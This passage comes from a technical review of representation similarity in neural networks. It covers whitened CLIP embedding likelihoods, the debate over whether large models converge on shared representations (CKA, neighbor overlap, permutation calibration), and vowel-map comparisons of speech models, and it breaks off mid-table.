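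A longer vector would then mean a less likely input. Researchers have used the score to judge captions and to detect generated images and videos. *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) states that the score approximates a likelihood only if the coordinates are normally distributed. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) points out that whitening doesn't make them so. Whitening sets only the means, variances and correlations.

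In 2025, Betser and colleagues offered evidence that CLIP's embeddings behave this way. They compared the lengths of whitened embeddings with Gaussian theory and found close agreement for images. Ahnouch and Elaachak repeated the analysis with 5,000 photographs and captions in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) and concluded that the agreement followed from arithmetic.

Each of the d whitened coordinates has a variance of 1, so the average squared length is d. If m is the average length and s its standard deviation, then

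s² = (average of ‖w‖²) − m² = d − m²

This holds for any dataset whitened with its own mean and covariance, whatever its distribution. Betser and colleagues' formula for the theoretical spread is correct if m is the average length of Gaussian vectors. But their published numbers match what the formula gives when m is the observed average. The test then compares the observed spread with itself, so it cannot fail.

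| | Observed average length | Observed spread | Published "theoretical" spread | Formula with the observed average | True Gaussian spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 27.43 | 3.94 | 3.96 | 3.95 | 0.707 |
| Captions | 28.49 | 5.72 | 6.60 | 6.61 | 0.707 |

For a standard Gaussian vector w in d dimensions, ‖w‖² has mean d and variance 2d, so the true standard deviation of the length is about √(2d)/(2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.707, for any large d. The observed spreads are 5.6 and 8.1 times as large.

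The identity fits the images better than the captions. The caption average of 28.49 exceeds √768, or 27.7, which is impossible for data whitened with its own statistics. The formula then requires the square root of a negative number, and the published 6.60 matches only if we drop the minus sign. The agreement is also poor, 5.72 against 6.60.

The re-analysis has a similar problem. Its caption embeddings have an average length of 27.07 and a spread of 5.18, and the squares of these add up to about 760 instead of 768. Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the shortfall to a compression effect of whitening, but they also prove that this effect cannot change the total. The error is small and does not affect the results for images.

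### Normal coordinates without normal lengths

The other evidence for the Gaussian assumption came from normality tests on the 768 coordinates. Betser and colleagues split 5,000 embeddings into 20 groups of 250 and tested each coordinate in each group. For images, 98.3% of the tests showed no significant departure from normality. Ahnouch and Elaachak got 98.7% with the same procedure, but when they tested all 5,000 images as one group, the pass rate fell to 26.4%. For captions, it fell from 92.3% to 2.6%. Truly Gaussian data still passed 96.4% of the time.

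A group of 250 is too small for the test to detect the way these coordinates depart from a normal distribution. Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are more common, averaged 0.44 for the image coordinates. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate that the test typically detects excess kurtosis above 0.93 in groups of 250 and above 0.21 in a group of 5,000.

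Large samples can also reveal departures too small to matter, and each coordinate on its own is in fact close to normal. The trouble is that small departures in the coordinates can add up to a large one in the length. Suppose that each image's whitened vector is a Gaussian vector multiplied by √S, where S is a random number for that image with mean 1 and variance V. Each coordinate then has an excess kurtosis of 3V, but the variance of the squared length is

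1 + V(1 + d/2)

times the Gaussian value. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate V at 0.137 for CLIP's images. This gives a kurtosis of only 0.41, but with d = 768 it multiplies the variance by about 54 and the standard deviation by about 7. The measured spread was six times that of Gaussian data. It is somewhat smaller than the simple model predicts because different directions share the image's scale only in part.

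CLIP's training gave no reason to expect Gaussian lengths. CLIP trains on unit-length vectors, which makes the cosine well defined, but its loss depends only on cosines, so the length before normalization is unconstrained. When Ahnouch and Elaachak multiplied every embedding in a batch by a random positive factor, the loss stayed at 35.766749. They also found that lengths were spread about six to seven and a half times too widely for a Gaussian in all six encoders they tested, including DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

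### Why the score still ranks well

If the distribution were the same in every direction but not Gaussian, longer vectors would still be less likely under a very wide range of length distributions. The Gaussian formula would then rank vectors correctly even though its probabilities were wrong.

The length is also informative. In CLIP, the 95 directions with the largest variance account for 66% of the embeddings' squared length before whitening but only 12% afterwards, because whitening gives all 768 directions equal weight. The score therefore depends mostly on directions in which ordinary images vary little and unusual images tend to stand out. Within an encoder, the score's correlation with the distance to an image's nearest neighbors averaged 0.80. That distance measures rarity without assuming a particular distribution.

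In a detection test, Ahnouch and Elaachak used the score to tell images in one dataset from those in five others. When the first dataset was COCO, a randomly chosen outside image scored higher than a randomly chosen COCO photograph 90% of the time for one CLIP model and 97% for DINOv2. The score computed from the low-variance directions alone did about as well. Ahnouch and Elaachak describe the two results as equal to three decimals in every setting, but their table shows differences of up to 0.009.

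Giving more weight to low-variance directions helps with only some tasks. In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) found that whitening lowered average classification accuracy for each of the eight text encoders tested, from 81% to 66% for LLaMA 2. Some of that loss may come from small datasets. One had 3,777 texts, fewer than LLaMA 2's 4,096 dimensions, and whitening can then make all texts equally distant from one another, as with the nonsense categories in the previous section.

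Probability thresholds based on a Gaussian distribution flag far too many ordinary photographs. Only 1% of Gaussian vectors in 768 dimensions are longer than about 29.35, so a detector with that cutoff should have a 1% false alarm rate. But the image vectors have an average length of 27.43 and a standard deviation of 3.92, which puts the cutoff only half a standard deviation above their average, and 31% of them exceed it.

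Setting the cutoff from the observed lengths of ordinary images, instead of the Gaussian formula, fixes the problem. Ahnouch and Elaachak's nominal 1% threshold then flagged 1.0% of images and 1.1% of captions. The check was easy to pass because it used the measured distribution of lengths as the true one. A new collection of images would need its own calibration.

Decisions about single images are less reliable than the overall ranking. The whitened embeddings are not distributed the same way in every direction, so two vectors of the same length can differ in likelihood. When Ahnouch and Elaachak adjusted the score for a single direction, the adjusted score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the original for images, and only 60% of the most extreme 1% stayed in that group.

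## Do large models converge on the same representation?

Researchers who compare whole networks also have to decide what counts as zero similarity. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger, more capable models recover more of the reality behind them.

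If the hypothesis is right, alignment researchers' findings about the concepts inside one model should often apply to other models, including more capable ones. Huh and colleagues also expect models to make fewer false statements as they grow, if the training data are varied and informative enough.

When other researchers corrected the similarity scores for chance in 2026, much of the convergence disappeared under some measures but survived under others. Researchers still disagree about why.

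### The evidence for convergence

Huh and colleagues gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions of those images to language models. They then asked whether two images that look similar to a vision model have captions that look similar to a language model. Their main measure was mutual k-nearest-neighbor overlap. For each input i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbors in one model and B(i) its k nearest neighbors in the other. Over n inputs,

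overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if both models give every input the same neighbors. If the models are unrelated, each neighbor in A(i) is also in B(i) with probability k/(n − 1). With k = 10 neighbors and n = 1,024 inputs, the null baseline (the average score for unrelated models) is about 0.01.

Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with vision models, but the highest overlap was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score means poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

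"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also argues from theory that some training methods make the inner product of two observations' representations reflect how often the observations occur together. If images and sentences recorded the same events without losing any information, models trained on either with these methods would arrive at the same inner products, up to a constant. Real captions omit most of what a picture shows, so the proof doesn't apply to the experiment.

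An appendix lists the processing steps. The researchers averaged each caption's token vectors, clipped extreme values, scaled the vectors to length 1, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. The last token's vector, used instead of the average, gave a strong signal only when they put the caption into a prompt.

The appendix also reports that their first attempts with CKA showed only a "very weak trend". They preferred neighbor overlap because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This argument is reasonable, and they disclosed the weak result, but their main evidence came from a measure they adopted after seeing it.

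### Width: why unrelated networks score above zero

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways a model's size can raise its similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. The first is through its width, the number of neurons in a layer.

Linear CKA is the cosine between two tables of inner products between inputs, one for each network. Suppose both networks assign every input d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input with itself, which is a sum of d squares and so about d. The other entries are sums of d random products, so their typical size is √d and their signs are random.

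When we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the results, the diagonal contributes about n × d × d, and the rest roughly cancels. The squared length of each table is about nd² from the diagonal plus n(n − 1)d from the other entries. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / [nd² + n(n − 1)d] = d / (d + n − 1)

With 1,024 dimensions and 1,025 inputs, two unrelated networks have a CKA of 1,024/2,048, or 0.5. Centering hardly changes this. Their 10-neighbor overlap is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. CKA is so much higher because it counts each input's similarity to itself as agreement between the networks, while neighbor overlap excludes these self-comparisons.

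Gröger and colleagues describe the CKA baseline as growing in proportion to d/n. That is accurate for narrow layers, but by the formula, the baseline levels off at 1 for wide ones. The models they tested had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input. Over that range, the formula gives baselines from 0.16 to 0.89 for two networks of equal width.

These figures are upper limits for real networks, whose representations vary mostly along a few directions. Their baseline depends on the effective dimension, which is the squared sum of the variances divided by the sum of the squared variances. A wide layer with an effective dimension of 50 has a baseline of only about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. But width still matters in practice. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of the same type but different sizes on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance rose with the models' combined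 width (correlation 0.88).

Width also inflates the score when the networks do have something in common. If their true CKA is c, the formula becomes

measured CKA ≈ (d + nc) / (d + n)

In the worked case, a true CKA of 0.2 would appear as 0.60.

### Depth: why the best of many layers scores higher

The second problem comes from reporting only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 24 and 12 layers have 288 possible pairs, while two with 80 and 40 layers have 3,200. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 288 would be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 3,200 about 3.6. Deeper models would therefore look more alike even if no layer matched any other.

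Adjacent layers resemble each other, so there are fewer independent chances at a high score than there are layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues prove that, even without independence, the inflation of the maximum score grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Layers also differ in effective dimension, and therefore in the score expected by chance, so a search for the maximum can select a pair that scores highly mainly because its baseline is high.

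### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level from the data. For two layers, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the similarity score with the inputs correctly matched, so that each image goes with its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores, including the original one. For a 5% significance level, the 191st is the threshold τ.
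4. Set the calibrated score to (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if the result is negative.

Shuffling destroys only the match between the two networks and doesn't change either network's width or variances. Rescaling keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets any score at or below the threshold to 0. The p-value is the share of all 201 scores (the original and 200 shuffled scores) that are at least as high as the original.

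In the worked example, the threshold is close to 0.5, so the measured 0.60 becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.2, which is the true value. The correction is less exact when the two networks have different effective dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and effective dimensions of 1,000 and 100, the calibrated score comes out about 14% too low by the same reasoning.

Researchers who report the best layer pair have to repeat the search for it when they calibrate the score. For each shuffle, they apply the same new order to every layer of one model, which preserves the resemblance between adjacent layers, then recompute the scores of all layer pairs and keep the highest. They set the threshold from the highest scores across shuffles. In simulations with unrelated networks, Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result, while repeating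 the search did not.

### What survived the re-test

They applied this to 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, including versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. They compared all 204 pairs on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' performance ranking. Procrustes similarity, which they computed only for the DINOv2 models, measures how well one representation fits the other after the best rotation.

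| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 neighbors | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Measures that use all the distances or inner products lost much of their trend, while neighbor overlap kept nearly all of it. A test with video models showed a similar pattern. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other.

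They write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, but the correlation between the two is still 0.45. That correlation is hard to interpret because the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models. The result also depends on the choice of vision models. On the DINOv2 models alone, the correlation for the equivalent RV coefficient was 0.31 after calibration.

The re-test is less damaging to the original paper than it may seem, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbor overlap, not CKA, and the neighbor-overlap trend held in the re-test. They also described the CKA trend as very weak, which is compatible with a high correlation because scores can follow a ranking closely while rising very little.

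Calibration tests only whether the models have any relationship. All 204 pairs passed this test with both CKA and neighbor overlap, most with the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. The dispute is about whether similarity grows with model size, and answering that question requires calibrated scores that are comparable across models.

### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that they may not be. The best observed score and the best chance score can come from different layers, and a layer with a high effective dimension can raise the threshold for the whole model. An invented example with two layer pairs shows the effect:

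| | Pair 1: observed (chance) | Pair 2: observed (chance) | Calibrated maximum | Pair 1 calibrated alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.15) | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Large model | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.32) | 0.04 | 0.32 |

In pair 1, the larger model is more similar to the vision model both before and after calibration. But the larger model's pair 2 has a high chance level, so the calibrated maximum falls from 0.18 to 0.04. The procedure is still a valid test for similarity, since it rarely finds any between unrelated models, but it measures the amount of similarity poorly.

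Shi and colleagues found such a reversal in the first LLaMA family, where calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from properties of each model alone. When they instead calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend kept its original sign. The family has only four sizes, so its correlations are fragile. The unchanged sign is therefore weak evidence of convergence, though enough to leave the question open.

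Earlier corrections to CKA avoid part of the problem. The width bias comes from comparing inputs with themselves, so unbiased CKA leaves the diagonal out of both tables and adjusts the remaining terms. Its average chance score is close to zero at any width. In simulations, Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched a debiased version from 2024. These corrections don't account for the search over layers, and they apply only to CKA.

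In the re-test, the correlation for unbiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, which is puzzling. For normally distributed data with 1,024 inputs, chance scores for unbiased CKA should vary by only about 0.001 around zero. Even the highest of several thousand chance scores should be small, so calibration should barely change the CKA scores. The average width bias can't explain the drop, because unbiased CKA had already removed it. Perhaps a few unusual inputs dominate some layers and make their chance scores erratic. Reporting unbiased CKA at fixed layers, with and without calibration, would help find the cause.

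### How local is a neighborhood?

Neighbor overlap has a free parameter, the number of neighbors k, and what a given k means depends on the size of the dataset. Ten neighbors are about the nearest 1% of 1,024 inputs. The nearest 1% of a million images would be 10,000 images, which few people would call a local neighborhood.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 and searched for neighbors in larger collections. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. When they set k to 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organize the details differently. For a captioned photograph of a car, for example, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same make.

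Two models could get an original score of 0.16, the highest that Huh and colleagues reported, by agreeing only on broad categories. Suppose that they sort 1,024 inputs into the same 16 equal categories but order the inputs within each category at random. Each input has 63 others in its category, so the expected overlap between the two models' sets of 10 nearest neighbors is 10/63, or about 0.16. Such models would also pass the permutation test easily.

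But the larger collection shows that the real models share more than 16 categories. With 15 million candidates, agreement on 16 categories alone would give an overlap of about 0.00001. The observed overlap is 0.008, which is hundreds of times higher and about 12,000 times the chance level. (Koepke and colleagues put the ratio to chance at about 800, which would be right for a collection of one million.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so an overlap below 1% is not convergence, however far above chance it is.

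Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the fixed k, because an input's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it in a denser collection, so the metric tests finer distinctions. The harder test does not explain the fall by itself, however. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way, alignment between two image models or two text models stayed stable. The fall therefore appears to reflect a real difference between image and text models at fine scales.

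Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between language performance and overlap weakened in a collection of one million items and leveled off for recent language models. Their results suggest that the convergence remaining after calibration is coarser than "local" implies.

### Neighbors, trees and distances

The re-test compared neighbor lists, which are local and ignore exact distances, with measures such as CKA, which are global and use exact distances. Either difference could explain why only the neighbor lists kept their trend. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. It counted the links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with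 the smallest total length.

This overlap also grew with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with neighbor overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge globally as well as locally when the comparison considers only which inputs are related.

A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models share, so the tree measure mostly repeats the neighbor measure with k = 1. The models shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict, but this overlap had no established trend with model size, so the evidence for global convergence is thin.

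The claim that models disagree about local distances has a similar weakness. Gröger and colleagues based it on a version of CKA that replaces each inner product with

exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

This value is 1 for identical inputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart, and it falls faster when σ is small. With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1 and the calibrated scores close to 0.

That setting is probably too strict to detect any agreement. In DINOv2, Koepke and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.80 between an image and its nearest neighbor among 1,024. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is then 0.40, and the formula gives e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. The tables for both models therefore have ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so they match however we shuffle the inputs. With σ = 0.5, the nearest neighbor gets a value of 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues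 found significant agreement at that setting.

The test by You and colleagues is more informative. They kept the neighbors that two models share and gave each one a weight that depends on how well the models agree on its distance. They first divided all distances in a model by a common reference distance, so that only relative distances mattered. The weight is

exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / t)

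where a smaller t demands closer agreement. For a mismatch of 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost zero at t = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original overlap remained on average:

| Strictness t | Shared neighbors | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The growth with model size also weakened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relationships much more than on distances. But the first two rows correspond to typical mismatches of roughly 10% to 17%, which may be fairly good agreement. To judge this, we would need to know how much the distances to near neighbors differ by chance. Shuffling the inputs doesn't provide that baseline, because it changes which neighbors the models share as well as the distances to them.

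This distinction matters for moving safety tools, such as probes and steering vectors, between models. These tools rely on directions, and two models can give every input the same nearest neighbors yet arrange the inputs so differently that no rotation maps a direction in one model onto the matching direction in the other.

### Centering again, and a measure with known error

Preprocessing also affects how much convergence researchers find. Huh and colleagues don't list centering among their steps, and their neighbor-overlap metric, unlike CKA, doesn't center the data itself. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy subtracted each model's mean over the dataset and then rescaled the vectors, which consistently raised the similarity between models. They see the mean as a bias of the individual model that hides a shared structure. This affects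 the trend with size only if some models gain more similarity than others. If weaker models gain more than stronger ones, part of the trend comes from leaving the mean in.

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation for why wider models look more alike. They treat a representation as a sum of a few feature vectors, one for each attribute of the input. A wider layer can fit feature vectors that are closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and the shared attributes are easier to detect. Across 30 models, feature vectors from sparse autoencoders became closer to perpendicular as width increased, but the raw embeddings did not.

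They say this refutes an explanation like the one Gröger and colleagues gave. But a shared offset can keep the inner products of raw embeddings high at any width, and CKA removes that offset before comparing embeddings. The shuffling experiment on vision models also measured the chance level directly, and it rose with width. Both explanations could be true, since one concerns real similarity and the other concerns the similarity expected by chance.

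A different approach is to replace CKA with a quantity that researchers can estimate without bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. The so-called unbiased CKA uses unbiased estimates of its numerator and of the terms in its denominator, but their ratio can still be biased. CKA measures the cosine between two centered tables of inner products. The centered kernel distance (CKD) measures the distance between them instead, which avoids the ratio.

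Their estimator leaves out comparisons of an input with itself and of a neuron with itself. If M is the number of inputs and N and N′ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two networks, its variance is at most a constant times

CKD² × e + e², where e = 1/M + 1/N + 1/N′

The error therefore shrinks as researchers add inputs and neurons, and it shrinks faster for networks that are nearly alike. It doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. Xiong and colleagues did not try to find a sharp value for the formula's constant, so the formula describes how the error falls but not how large it is. For error bars, they recommend repeatedly resampling both inputs and neurons, except when the distance is close to zero. In that case resampling is unreliable, and a permutation test works better.

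They criticize permutation calibration because it corrects the zero point but leaves the bias that comes from sampling inputs and neurons. This bias matters most in neuroscience, where researchers record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers can read every neuron in an AI model, so they need to correct for sampled neurons only if they want to know about a hypothetical, much wider network.

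Xiong and colleagues tested the distance on artificial networks and recordings from monkeys' visual cortex, but not on the trend that Huh and colleagues reported. To test that trend, researchers would first have to make another normalization choice to put models of different sizes on the same scale, because doubling one network's activations changes this distance but leaves CKA unchanged.

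## Vowels in fifteen languages: changing the measure or changing the items compared

Disputes like the one over convergence are hard to settle because nobody knows how similar two networks really are. If neighbor overlap rises with model size and calibrated CKA doesn't, researchers have no correct value to check either against. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, describes two substitutes for that value. Researchers can check whether a measure tracks differences in the networks' predictions, or they can build groups of networks that should be similar within each group and different between groups.

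In October 2026, Khaous and Wisniewski compared speech models with an arrangement of vowels derived independently from acoustics, and concluded that the choice of vowels matters more than the choice of measure. Earlier critics had varied the measure or the representations, but not the items compared.

### Testing measures against accuracy

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They compared linear CKA with two main alternatives. PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate most strongly, then averages the correlations with more weight on the directions that matter most to the layer. Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible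 and measures the remaining mismatch:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖*

X and Y have one row per input, R is any rotation or reflection, and ‖ ‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. If we first center both matrices and scale them to length 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of the same singular values, so the largest ones dominate. Suppose a representation has a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along each of 50 others. Deleting the 50 small directions removes a third of the variance, but linear CKA between the original and the reduced version is still 0.998, while the Procrustes distance is 0.37.

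Ding and colleagues found this weakness in the language model BERT. They deleted directions from its last layer, starting with those of smallest variance, until each measure showed a bigger change than a new training seed causes. They also tracked how accurately a simple classifier could still predict a sentence's sentiment from the layer. Accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

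| Measure | Share of directions deleted before detection | Accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA did best on this test but failed the opposite one. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two networks that differed only in their seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

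Procrustes was the most consistent measure by a small margin. On the language tests, the average rank correlation between distance and difference in accuracy was 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On the vision tests, Procrustes and CKA were about equal. When the accuracies came from unusual test sentences involving antonyms or numbers, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

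### Changing the score without changing the behavior

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, changed CKA without changing a network's abilities. In an image classifier's last hidden layer, they moved the representations of one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to about zero, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from either version.

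Moving a single point far enough has the same effect, because its inner product with itself comes to outweigh everything else in the table. For a point of typical length among n inputs, their theorem implies that CKA approaches about

√(effective dimension) / n

With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 25, that is 0.0005.

Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its layers, including a pattern shaped like a Christmas tree. Accuracy was 85.9% before retraining and between 85.3% and 85.7% afterward. These manipulations were deliberate, and they acknowledge that some may not arise in many applications. They recommend using several measures.

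But several measures may give conflicting results. Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) studied comparisons between neural networks and brains, and *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites their work as evidence that different measures rank models inconsistently. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compared recurrent networks with recordings from monkeys. The measures differed on which networks were closest to the recordings, and even on whether the networks were closer than altered copies of the recordings were.

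### Vowels as an outside reference

Since the 1950s, phoneticians have mapped vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which track the tongue's height and how far back it sits. Standard signal processing recovers both from a recording, so the distances between vowels on this map give a reference that doesn't depend on any of the models under test.

Khaous and Wisniewski asked whether pre-trained speech models reproduce this map better than spectral features do. Spectral features use fixed formulas to summarize how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies. The recordings covered 15 languages, from Spanish with five vowel categories to English with 28. For each of 27 representations, they averaged the vectors in each vowel category and compared the averages with the map by RSA, using cosine distance for the representations and Euclidean distance for the map.

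An RSA score of 0.85 is hard to interpret unless we know what an uninformative system would score. The researchers therefore built an anchored scale, on which 0% is the median score of nine untrained networks with the same designs as the speech models, and 100% is the score of the map compared with itself.

| Representation | Median RSA score | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| The map compared with itself | 0.99997 | 100% |
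| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.900 | 80% |
| Spectral features | 0.854 | 71% |
| Neural audio compression | 0.842 | 68% |
| Four raw resonances | 0.757 | 51% |
| Untrained networks | 0.502 | 0% |
| Image model applied to sound | 0.330 | −35% |

The gap between pre-trained models and spectral features is 0.0467, or 9.4% of the scale.

The raw resonances score surprisingly low, since they include the two used to make the map. The difference must come from the two extra resonances and from the processing, such as cosine distance. The top control can't have gone through the same processing. In two dimensions, cosine distance ignores how far a vowel lies from the origin, so it could not reproduce the map's Euclidean distances almost perfectly. The control probably used the same distance on both sides. This doesn't affect the scale, since a perfect score is 1 either way, but it means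 the control doesn't test the whole procedure.

### Which vowels, and how many

To test the effect of the choice of vowels, Khaous and Wisniewski drew 500 random subsets of the English categories at each of several sizes. Their tables indicate that they compared one speech model, HuBERT-large, with one set of 40 spectral features. The last column below is a rough estimate of how often the spectral features would do better if the gaps between the two were normally distributed.

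| Vowel categories | Average gap | Standard deviation between draws | Estimated share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 | 26% |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 | 1% |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – | – |

Two analysts who each drew five categories would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average gap of 0.0545. Changing the number of categories changes the average gap by only 0.005. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that it matters which categories researchers compare but not how many.

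However, the number of categories affects how much the choice of categories can change the result. The standard deviation falls by a factor of six as the number rises from five to 20, partly because five categories give only ten distances to rank, and partly because larger subsets overlap more. Two random sets of 20 out of 28 share about 14 categories, while two sets of five share about one. The headline comparison therefore applies to very small sets. Spanish is the only language in the sample with five categories, and an analyst who used its full inventory would have no subset to choose.

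The random subsets also include some that no linguist would pick. Keeping only subsets about as spread out on the map as real vowel inventories reduced the standard deviation at five categories by 22%, to 0.113.

The map fixes how the vowels are arranged, but it doesn't determine which gap is correct, either. Two analysts who compare different vowels can both be right about their own set. A result from five vowels is wrong only if the analyst presents it as a fact about English vowels in general.

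Merging categories also changes the comparison. Combining the 28 English categories into 12 raised every score, but by an average of 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. This reduced a strong speech model's lead over its untrained counterparts from 0.317 to 0.224.

### Which stretches of audio count

Researchers often discard very short vowels, whose resonances are hard to measure. Khaous and Wisniewski varied the minimum length from 0 to 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features did better, the gap went from −0.047 with no minimum to −0.002 at 100 milliseconds, so an analyst's choice of minimum would determine whether they reported an advantage for spectral features or no difference. Across all 15 languages, changing the minimum moved the gap by 0.043, but the uncertainty interval includes zero.

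They had hoped to predict how much the filter would distort the comparison by checking which vowels it removes. Russian lost the most, as they expected, because its unstressed vowels are often short. But Russian ranked only fourth in how much the filter changed the comparison, and across languages the correlation between this change and the bias in the discarded vowels was 0.12. They therefore advise researchers to rerun the analysis at several thresholds.

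### What changing the measure does

The pre-trained models score higher on RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes. The raw gaps are 0.047, 0.029 and 0.012, but untrained networks also score differently on the three measures, at 0.50, 0.67 and 0.83. CKA's high untrained score may come partly from its width bias, which is large with so few vowels. On each measure's anchored scale, the gaps are more similar, at 9.4%, 8.7% and 6.7%.

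Switching measures therefore changes the gap by at most 2.7 percentage points. With sets of 14 English vowels, the gap differs by 10.7 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles of random draws.

This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measures would give. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that many popular measures, such as RSA and CKA, are closely related. Centering a table of squared Euclidean distances gives the inner products that linear CKA compares, apart from a constant factor. Changing a setting within one measure can matter more than switching measures. Using cosine instead of Euclidean distance for the vowel map increased the RSA gap by 77%, or 7.2 points.

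Khaous and Wisniewski rank the choice of vowels above all the other choices they tested, but the evidence for putting it first is weak. The uncertainty interval for the choice of vowels, 9.5 to 12.1 points, is narrow because it comes from 500 draws in one language. The intervals for most other choices come from resampling languages, and the one for the minimum length is −4.1 to 21.1 points. The order also depends on how they summarize the draws. If they use the standard deviation instead of the distance between percentiles, the choice of vowels changes the gap by 8.7 points, about the same as the minimum length (8.6) and merging (8.3).

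### Rankings of models and of languages

Many published claims are about rankings rather than the size of a gap. The next table shows the rank correlation between the rankings before and after a change. The "16 representations" column leaves out the untrained networks and the image model.

| Change | 27 representations | 16 representations | 15 languages, by score | 15 languages, by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
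| New draw of 14 English vowels | 0.93 | 0.84 | – | – |
| New draw of 5 English vowels | 0.54 | 0.31 | – | – |
| RSA to Procrustes, English | 0.87 | 0.64 | – | – |
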